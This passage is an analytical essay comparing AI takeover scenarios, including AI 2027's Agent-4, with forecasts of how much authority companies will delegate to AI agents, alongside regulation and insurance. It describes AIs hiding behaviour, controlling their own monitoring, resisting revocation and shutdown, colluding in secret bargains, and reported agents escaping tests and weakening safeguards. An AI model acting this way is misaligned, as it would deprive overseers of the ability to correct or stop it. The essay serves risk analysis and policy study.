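6. The American and Chinese AIs each persuade their own side to build weapons and robot factories under AI management. They then strike a secret bargain with each other, and in 2030 their joint successor kills nearly everyone.

Agent-4 never tries to escape from its data centre. Kokotajlo and colleagues reason that it doesn't need to, since it will be given more responsibility as long as it seems loyal. Prior approval is still formally required at step 5, months after the authors think people lost any plausible chance of keeping control. The number of decisions that still require human approval would therefore be a very poor measure of who was in charge.

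*AI 2027* has a second ending that branches from the same point, in which OpenBrain slows down and people stay in control. The two endings differ in whether people take authority back when the evidence is worrying but inconclusive.

Later revisions have mostly concerned dates. In July 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues made their median date for a "superhuman coder", the scenario's first big milestone, a year and a half later. In November 2025, they noted that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, while their median estimates were somewhat later. These notes change when the handovers might happen, but not their order.

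### Five conditions

None of these authors publishes a checklist of what an AI must control, but five conditions follow from what the AIs in their accounts have to do:

- **Breadth across organisations.** AI acts inside so many companies and public bodies that no single one can remove it.
- **Coordination between copies.** Separate copies, or separate models, work towards the same end without a person directing them.
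- **Power to stop people revoking access.** The AI can hide its behaviour, control the monitoring, persuade the people in charge, or resist by force. It may also be enough that people can't manage without it.
- **Secure compute.** The AI has computers that its opponents can't find, reach or switch off.
- **Reach into physical systems.** The AI directs robots, factories, weapons or people who follow its instructions.

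| Condition | Christiano | Kulveit and colleagues | Karnofsky, widespread AI | *AI 2027* | Amodei's botnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth across organisations | Yes, given | Yes, given | Yes, given | Late; one company is enough at first | Yes, taken |
| Coordination between copies | No, failing together is enough | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Power to stop revocation | Yes, through dependence | Yes, through lost human influence | Yes, by hiding and then by force | Yes, by deceit and persuasion, then by force | Yes, by spreading |
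| Secure compute | Not specified | No | Yes, the central problem | Yes, the company's own | Yes, hijacked computers |
| Reach into physical systems | In the version with armies and police | Not specified | Yes | Yes, at the end | No |

Preventing revocation of the AI's authority is the only condition that all five scenarios need from the start. The AI can meet it without any special permission. For example, OpenBrain's committee had the legal power to withdraw Agent-4 and chose not to use it. On Anne's server, the clearest danger sign was an AI that could grant itself more access, but an AI whose owner always agrees to its requests could end up with the same access.

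Breadth matters partly because it limits how carefully people can monitor AI systems. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano agreed that people have a better chance of understanding these systems when there are fewer of them and more human work goes into each deployment. He also said that some risk would remain after removing almost any single factor on his list. The five conditions are therefore better understood as factors that make a takeover easier than as requirements that must all be met.

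OpenBrain makes two of its most consequential decisions in IT operations when it lets one AI run its cyber security and another design its monitoring. Either job would give an AI influence over the evidence people use to decide whether to trust it. An agent that restarts web servers has far less of that influence, even if it needs no approval. In this scenario, the kind of system an agent manages matters more than the number of actions it takes without approval.

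The scenarios also assume capabilities that permissions alone can't supply. According to a law firm's summary, Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards*, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) treats loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. This could arise if systems learned to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans. An agent with unlimited access to a company's network but neither of those abilities might cause a terrible outage, but people would still regain control of the network.

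Kokotajlo and colleagues make a related assumption about secrecy. In their scenario, AIs by 2027 reason in internal numbers that people can't read, rather than in words as earlier models did. They acknowledge that if AIs still reasoned in mostly honest English when they automated research, people would notice misbehaviour much more easily, and the story would be more hopeful.

### Objections to hacking and numbers

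Security professionals criticised Amodei's forecast. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, Sabin (2026) quotes Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify, who considers taking over the whole internet nearly impossible and very expensive because it is made up of so many different networks and technologies. Greg Notch of Expel, another security company, called a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that people can invent endless plots if they don't have to explain the steps. Sabin adds that the agents in the Hugging Face incident were taking a hacking test with their safety filters turned off.

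Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, raised the objection most relevant to secure compute. An ordinary botnet costs its owner little to run, but a swarm of AI agents needs a model and a lot of computing. The provider of a commercial model can monitor the swarm and cut it off, while running an open-source model requires somebody to pay for the computers. Lee called this "a clear leash" that defenders have never had on a botnet.

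Other professionals in the same article thought a swarm could do enormous damage without controlling everything. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel said agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software suppliers to have global effects. That supports Amodei's estimate of the damage better than his claim about the entire internet. Lee's leash also works only if someone notices the swarm and acts, and it would be much weaker against an AI that already had its own money and computers. But Karnofsky's escaped AI would be on the leash at first, when it has only a few copies, so the objection applies to his scenario too.

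Karnofsky answers several objections himself:

- **AIs have no bodies.** He replies that AIs could recruit people, earn money and operate robots remotely. If a very large population of skilled people on another planet were attacking civilisation through the internet alone, he thinks we should worry.
- **Many companies and governments would have AI, so they would balance each other.** He replies that this fails if the AIs cooperate with each other against people, because only the total strength of each side would matter.
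- **There would be warning signs.** He expects some, but points out that civil wars and revolutions also have warning signs and can still break out quickly once people see a chance to succeed.

The answer about balance is the weakest, because it depends on cooperation that he largely assumes. He notes that AIs could easily communicate, for example by email, but communication doesn't give two AIs a common goal. *AI 2027* does include a reason to cooperate. The American and Chinese AIs have different goals but prefer a bargain to a war, so they design a joint successor that serves both. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that nobody could build such a successor today, and that each side would still have to check that the other had really handed over control. If AIs couldn't make reliable bargains, competing AIs might expose one another, which would help people keep control.

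Christiano is more pessimistic about warning signs for a different reason. If people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would justify expensive precautions. The Hugging Face incident is some evidence against this view, although it did minimal economic damage. Amodei cites it as one of two reasons for wanting to slow AI development, but he also warns that people could easily dismiss it. In *AI 2027*, people discuss the warning signs at length, and the committee still overrules the researchers.

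### Objections to motives, detail and authors

People also dispute why an AI would want power at all. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei objected that arguments predicting an AI takeover contain a hidden assumption that AIs pursue a single, coherent, narrow goal. A reader replied in *On the adolescence of technology*, a LessWrong discussion, that this is a conclusion people have carefully argued for, not a hidden assumption.

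The objection that AIs may not naturally develop a single goal applies to some scenarios more than others. Christiano's scenario requires only that many different goals would make influence useful. He also offers the reassurance that developers adjust AIs gradually, so an AI may already be doing roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 has a jumble of conflicting drives, such as writing code that works and gaining knowledge, and its loyalty to OpenBrain wears away during training. Agent-5 has one overriding goal only because Agent-4 gave it one. Someone who doubts that AIs naturally develop a single goal could therefore accept the story as far as Agent-4, which already runs the company's security.

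Kulveit and colleagues avoid the question of motive, but *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that such scenarios all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while people still did most of the important work, the erosion might stop as well. A slow decline is also hard to test for. As Christiano admits, in the short term it would look much like corporate lobbying or any organisation whose managers ignore its owners. A lack of evidence could therefore mean either that no decline was happening or that it was at an early stage.

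Notch complained about missing steps, but *AI 2027* has the opposite problem of including so many. If a story has five uncertain steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole sequence has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵). Eli Lifland, a co-author, accepted this trade-off in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He said that a vague story is more likely to be true, but a specific one is valuable because it offers definite hypotheses, even if a particular one is unlikely. Christiano wrote in 2019 that any precise vision of catastrophe would be highly unlikely. Both points are reasonable if there are many routes to the same outcome, since the chances of the separate routes add up. But neither shows how many routes there are or how likely each one is, so the scenarios are more useful for identifying what an AI would need than for estimating how likely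 it is to get it.

Critics also question Anthropic's commercial interests. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. These interests are a good reason to have someone other than Anthropic decide how fast AI should advance, but they have no bearing on whether a swarm could build such a botnet.

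Amodei has since taken a more specific position. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, and proposed laws that would require independent evaluators inside AI companies and limit how fast AI can improve itself. He wrote that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. OpenBrain's committee had to make that choice without a legal requirement either way.

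## Projected authority compared with what the scenarios require

If Gartner's forecasts for 2028 to 2030 come true, AI agents will work in most large companies and do much of the routine IT work without asking anyone. Most of these agents would still be far from meeting the five conditions that make a takeover easier. Agents at the companies that develop AI come closest, but the forecasts from Gartner and TM Forum don't cover those companies.

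### Condition by condition

The table compares the five conditions with the authority that forecasts and current projects would give AI. The last column extrapolates from what OpenAI has disclosed about its own agents.

| Condition | Enterprise IT | Telecoms | Plants | AI developers' data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth across organisations | Partly: agents in most companies, each confined to one | Partly: whole regions, but one operator's network | No: one process or site | Partly: one company, whose models work in many others |
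| Coordination between copies | Partly, inside a company | Partly, inside a network | Partly, between neighbouring controllers | Mostly: many copies of one model on shared work |
| Power to stop revocation | No, unless staff can't manage without the AI | Same | Same | Partly, if agents run security and monitoring |
| Secure compute | No | No | No | Partly: agents work on the computers that run AI, but people can shut them down |
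| Reach into physical systems | No | Slight: antennas and power saving | Yes, but a few settings at a time | Slight: cooling |

The forecasts come closest to meeting the condition of breadth. Agents in 70% of enterprises would be about as widespread as the AIs in Christiano's stories. But each agent would get its authority from one company, and only over that company's systems. Many of the agents would share a supplier, though. According to Itential, Gartner expects agent platforms to absorb tools that companies now run separately, so one supplier's agent may come to do more within each customer. A flaw in a new model version could then appear in many companies on the same day, although the supplier could also withdraw that version everywhere at once if somebody noticed the flaw.

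Forecasts count agents or companies but don't cover how agents work together. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a purchasing agent whose output other agents gradually come to trust without checking. In their example, an attacker who compromises one minor tool gains the agent's access to contracts and payments, and the logs look legitimate because the actions came from a trusted agent. The example shows how one compromised agent could mislead a company's other agents, but it is very different from a scenario in which copies of an AI share a secret goal. Agents in different companies would need a reason to cooperate and a way to communicate, and no forecast shows that they would have either.

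An operations agent also runs on computers that its supplier or owner can switch off. AI developers are a partial exception because their agents work on the machines that train and run AI models. But OpenAI could still shut down the affected service after its agents compromised its research infrastructure.

Industrial plants best meet the scenarios' physical condition, but the AI controllers that move valves can't plan, and the language models that can plan mostly do business tasks. Software that supervises a whole control room, like the system Honeywell is testing at Ruwais, is a step towards combining planning with control of equipment.

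### An agent that restarts servers

Suppose Anne's employer lets an agent restart web servers without approval, and the agent turns out to have goals that nobody intended. It could restart the servers repeatedly at the busiest hour. Customers would complain, and an administrator would remove the agent's role, which was its only means of causing an outage. The company would then have to repair the damage. Cloudflare's clean-up job had much more power than this agent, and engineers stopped it 33 minutes after they noticed the failures.

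The main gap between the forecast authority and what the scenarios require is that the agent can reach only one company's servers and can't stop anyone from taking its access away. Giving it more tasks of the same kind would make an outage worse without closing the gap.

Permissions can grow by accident, though. In the agencies' purchasing example, the organisation gave the agent broad access to reduce friction and checked its permissions only when it was first deployed. An agent that collects permissions this way might eventually be able to assign roles, and could then restore access that an administrator had removed. But the company's most senior administrators and the cloud provider would still have authority over the whole account.

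People may also become unable to revoke an agent's access even if the agent does nothing to stop them, for instance because staff at a plant like Yokkaichi have forgotten how to do the work manually. CISA notes that some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work, and it wants contracts to specify when an operator can disable such features. Without that clause, a water company could own its pumps and still depend on a supplier's AI to run them.

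A more serious objection is that a capable AI with unintended goals would not stay within its authority. It could search the servers for passwords, copy itself elsewhere, or hide what it was doing. The agencies warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down. If AIs become good at this, they could gain the access the scenarios require without being given it, and a forecast of how much authority companies will delegate would be little help in predicting when. Delegated authority still affects where such an AI starts, because an agent with credentials for live servers needs to steal less access than a chatbot that can only answer questions.

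### Working out a share

Multiplying two of Gartner's forecasts gives a rough ceiling on how much IT work might run without people. If 70% of enterprises deploy agents in infrastructure operations, and people take part in only 40% of IT operations workflows, then 60% of workflows need nobody:

70% × 60% = 42%

The two figures are hard to combine because the 70% counts enterprises in 2029, while the 60% counts workflows in 2028. Their product, 42%, is the share of all workflows only if every enterprise has about the same number of workflows and the 60% describes enterprises that use agents. If the 60% already covers all enterprises, the share is 60%. If it covers only workflows that involve agents, and those are a fifth of the total in a typical adopting enterprise, the share is about 8% (0.70 × 0.20 × 0.60). Some of the workflows that run without people may also be ordinary scripts.

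The 42% figure gives sorting alerts the same weight as rebuilding a database. To get closer to the scenarios, the table below includes three guesses, each with a low and a high figure, and multiplies cumulatively from top to bottom.

| Share of workflows | Low guess | Result | High guess | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No person takes part | 42% | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| The AI can also change a live system | 25% | 10.5% | 50% | 21% |
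| Other organisations also depend on that system | 5% | 0.5% | 20% | 4.2% |
| The company also couldn't take the authority back within a day | 2% | 0.01% | 10% | 0.42% |

The guess about changing live systems rests on Gartner's advice about where to start. Of the three tasks Gartner suggests, only fixing known errors changes anything on a server. The guess about dependence is based on most companies running systems mainly for themselves. The main exceptions are cloud providers, telecom operators and software suppliers. The guess about revocation has almost no evidence behind it. AWS managed for eight days without its DNS automation, which suggests that a low figure is reasonable, but AWS has more engineers than most companies.

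The result is between one workflow in 240 and one in 9,500. The two columns differ by a factor of about 40, so finding out how many companies could manage without their agents is much more useful than arguing about whether to start from 42% or 60%.

Multiplying the guesses assumes that they are independent, and they probably aren't. An agent that runs a system many organisations depend on is likely to be one of the hardest to do without. If half of the agents with that much reach could not be removed within a day, the low result would rise about 25-fold, from 0.01% to about 0.26%.

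Even a tiny share can amount to many workflows. If 10,000 large enterprises had 1,000 workflows each, the low column would give about 1,050 workflows that run alone, affect other organisations and are hard to remove quickly. The high column would give 42,000. Spread across separate companies, each would be a separate risk of a bad outage. They would add up to something like a takeover only if the agents acted or failed together.

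Chief information officers surveyed by Gartner (2025) expect AI to do 25% of IT work alone by 2030, less than the 42%.

### Three paths

On the slowest path, authority grows at the pace of earlier automation. Gartner's estimate of the share of network activities that remain manual fell from 67% in 2025 to just over 65% in April 2026. At two points a year, it would not reach 40% until late 2038. That date is only rough, because this measure differs from the share of workflows involving people and a single year's change is mostly noise. Narrow jobs would be automated much faster, as choosing between network links was with SD-WAN. On this path, agents in the early 2030s would diagnose most faults and repair a short list of them alone, and none of the five conditions would be close to being met.

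Gartner's predictions and the later stages of the plans announced by TM Forum and China Mobile fall between 2028 and 2030. Gartner predicts, according to Itential's page, that agents will reshape 50% of infrastructure and operations organisations by 2030. If all of this happened on time, AI would have breadth in the weak sense of working nearly everywhere. The roadmaps include no plan to let agents change their own permissions or operate without an off-switch, so the condition that every scenario requires would remain largely unmet.

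Current results suggest that many companies will be late. Gartner (2026) surveyed 782 infrastructure and operations leaders in November and December 2025 and found that only 28% of AI projects in their field fully succeeded and met expectations for financial return, while 20% failed outright. The 28% probably understates how often the AI did its job, because a project can work technically and still miss its financial target. But managers who don't see a return have little reason to give the same AI more authority.

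Delegation could go faster where models improve quickly and competitors are close behind. The best available trend comes from OpenAI, whose agents completed without help an estimated 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March 2026 and 46% in October. The share they failed or needed help with fell by about 30% in those seven months, from 77% to 54%. If it kept falling at that rate, agents would complete 80% of such tasks alone by mid-2028 and 95% by autumn 2030. Two data points are a weak basis for a trend, and models could also improve faster, since AI now does some of the research on its successors.

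A company racing a rival might not wait for 95%. In *AI 2027*, the fictional developer hands its cyber security to an AI by September 2027, or by early 2029 if that step is delayed as much as the scenario's first milestone was. On this path, between 2028 and 2030, a few AI developers could depend on agents for security and monitoring while most companies are still debating when agents need human approval.

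### Whether better AI makes the record irrelevant

Someone who expects the fastest path can argue that the failed forecasts of the 2010s are no guide. In 2017, software could not turn an engineer's intention into settings for equipment from four manufacturers, but agents now can. In early tests, agents resolved about one in nine operations faults, and they can now repair most faults of that kind. Better AI may also remove obstacles that people used to blame for delays. For example, an agent could compile the equipment records that intent-based networking needed, or document twenty years of forgotten firewall rules.

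The opposing view is that companies' trust, their liability for damage and the age of their equipment determine how fast AI gains authority, and that better models change these slowly. Gartner's survey supports this view. Of the leaders surveyed, 77% had at least one successful AI project, and most of those attributed the success to fitting AI into existing workflows and to full support from business executives. However, leaders may prefer explanations that credit their own management, and the survey predates the models of 2026. CISA's guidance says that many plants rely on older equipment without standard data formats, and that AI may not meet the strict timing requirements of industrial control. A more capable language model can translate a data format, but it is often too slow for the process it would have to control.

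Cases where the AI was already good enough are a better test of whether anything besides capability delays the handover of authority. ENEOS formally adopted its controller about a year after a successful 35-day trial, and Google took about two years to go from recommending cooling settings to letting AI apply them. If capability had been the only obstacle, the handovers would have followed within weeks. The typical delay is probably longer, since these are successes the companies chose to publicise.

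The evidence from programmers points the other way. Users of Claude Code who had completed several hundred sessions let it act without asking about twice as often as newcomers, after five months at most. These users needed nobody's permission, worked on new equipment and could throw away bad results. Delegation therefore meets the most resistance at companies with old systems, cautious managers and outside customers to compensate, and the least at AI developers, which have modern equipment, staff who trust the models, and strong competitors. Past failures are a good guide to what a regional bank or a refinery will do by 2030, but a poor guide to what an AI company will do.

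### What the EU's rules would allow

The EU's AI Act sets the strictest legal limits on delegation in infrastructure, but they do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the rules on high-risk uses, which include critical infrastructure. The rules were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but were delayed partly because the European standards bodies twice missed deadlines for the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

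When the rules do apply, they will require that people be able to stop an AI, but not that they approve its actions. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the rule on human oversight, the people in charge of a high-risk system must be able to monitor it, override or reverse its output, and halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. Oversight has to match the risks and the system's autonomy. The article requires at least two people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, with some exceptions for police and border control. It has no similar rule for power grids.

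This targets the right condition, because a working stop button makes revocation easier. But few of the systems in Gartner's and TM Forum's forecasts would need one by law. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, explains the Commission's draft guidelines. An AI system counts as high-risk infrastructure only if it meets all three of these tests:

- Its purpose is to act as a safety component, which directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm.
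- It helps to run critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.
- A government has formally designated the organisation using it as a critical entity.

The draft classifies AI as high-risk if it controls the fire alarms in a cloud data centre or looks for anomalies in power grid data to monitor the grid's stability. It excludes AI that manages trouble tickets, optimises a network or predicts its load, as well as AI used purely for cyber security. An agent that restarts servers would therefore probably not be high-risk. Nor would an AI that took over an AI developer's cyber security, which is one of the two handovers that matter most in *AI 2027*. The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which covers AI developers as suppliers of models.

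Companies also have a reason to install AI early. McCann FitzGerald reports that systems already in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030. Suppliers of agents replace the underlying model every few months, so the value of this exemption depends on whether regulators treat a new model as a significant change. The guidelines may not settle that question. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a briefing by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, notes that they will not be binding even in their final form, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

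Government advice elsewhere is stricter but voluntary. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated in July that companies should start with lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy and privileges. A company that followed this advice could let an agent sort alerts and restart a spare server on its own. That company could also count towards Gartner's 50%, depending on how Gartner interprets "minimal human involvement".

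### What insurers will pay for

Insurance could limit delegation more quickly than law, because a company that has to pay for its agent's mistakes has a direct reason to keep requiring human approval for dangerous actions. Cyber insurers are now deciding which of those mistakes they cover. A traditional policy covers losses such as ransom payments, interrupted business and the cost of restoring systems. If a company's own agent deletes its database, it may be unclear whether the policy applies, because nobody hacked the company.

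Rooprai and Saini (2026), in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*, report that insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their policy wording as they try to settle whether an autonomous AI fits the usual definition of an attacker, and who is liable when an AI's action causes a loss. The reviews followed disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their agents had escaped test environments and attacked companies without direct instructions, though no damage was reported. Several insurers also sell cover for specific AI risks, such as a model that performs badly or invents information. A server outage caused by an agent might not be covered by either these policies or traditional cyber insurance. Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, suggests that disputes over such losses may already be forming.

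Insurers seem to be excluding AI from their policies faster than they are adding cover for it. Erin Kenneally made this claim to Hinton (2026) in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*. She founded a company that helps insurers price AI risk, so she would benefit if they decided they needed better evidence, but her claim fits the uncertainty that Rooprai and Saini describe.

Exclusions can slow delegation only if companies know about them, and according to Hinton's headline, most don't. A manager who believes the company is covered will let an agent act alone as readily as before, and may reconsider only after an insurer refuses a claim. Insurers could do more by offering cheaper cover to companies that require approval for deletions or limit how many machines an agent can change at once. This would be a familiar method, since insurers already ask about security measures when they sell cyber policies.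 Neither exclusions nor discounts would have much effect on the largest technology companies, which can absorb most losses themselves.

### A few important sites

Average adoption may be the wrong measure. According to Bengio and colleagues, the likelihood and severity of a loss of control depend partly on how critical a workplace's systems are, what channels the AI has to the outside world, and what the AI has permission to do. An agent on a company's holiday-booking server scores low on criticality even if it has total control of the server. An agent that manages accounts and access rights at an AI developer scores high on all three factors.

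*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) names critical national infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development as high-stakes settings. It argues that economic and strategic pressure will eventually bring society to a "state of vulnerability" unless people manage that pressure deliberately. In that state, advanced AI systems have enough access, permissions and ability to cause a loss of control, or could get them without help, and only a trigger is missing. Because the definition includes access that an AI could acquire for itself, an inventory of permissions would not be enough to show whether society had reached that state.

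Concentration helps people who want to prevent this, because there are only a few leading AI developers, they employ people who understand the models, and outsiders could inspect them much more easily than 10,000 enterprises. But OpenAI took away its agents' access only after they had compromised its infrastructure, and two of its internal agents weakened the safeguards a developer would rely on to notice the next case.

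How much the few sites matter depends on the scenario. In *AI 2027*, one company's decisions are enough, so the share of ordinary enterprises using agents barely matters until late in the story. Average adoption is a better measure for the accounts by Christiano and by Kulveit and colleagues, in which nobody seizes a particular site. Even there, it should count only work that people could no longer take back. A company whose staff still know how to run its network could take that work back, however many agents it uses.

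AI could also gain authority all at once. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) identifies seven critical domains in which a government might hand over power to deal with a crisis and so lose control of that domain. It leaves how AI might trigger such a loss to later research. The rush to install security patches in autumn 2026 created the same pressure on a smaller scale. Forecasts of steady growth from 5% of enterprises to 70% leave out this kind of decision, which a single government or company could make in an afternoon and then find hard to reverse.
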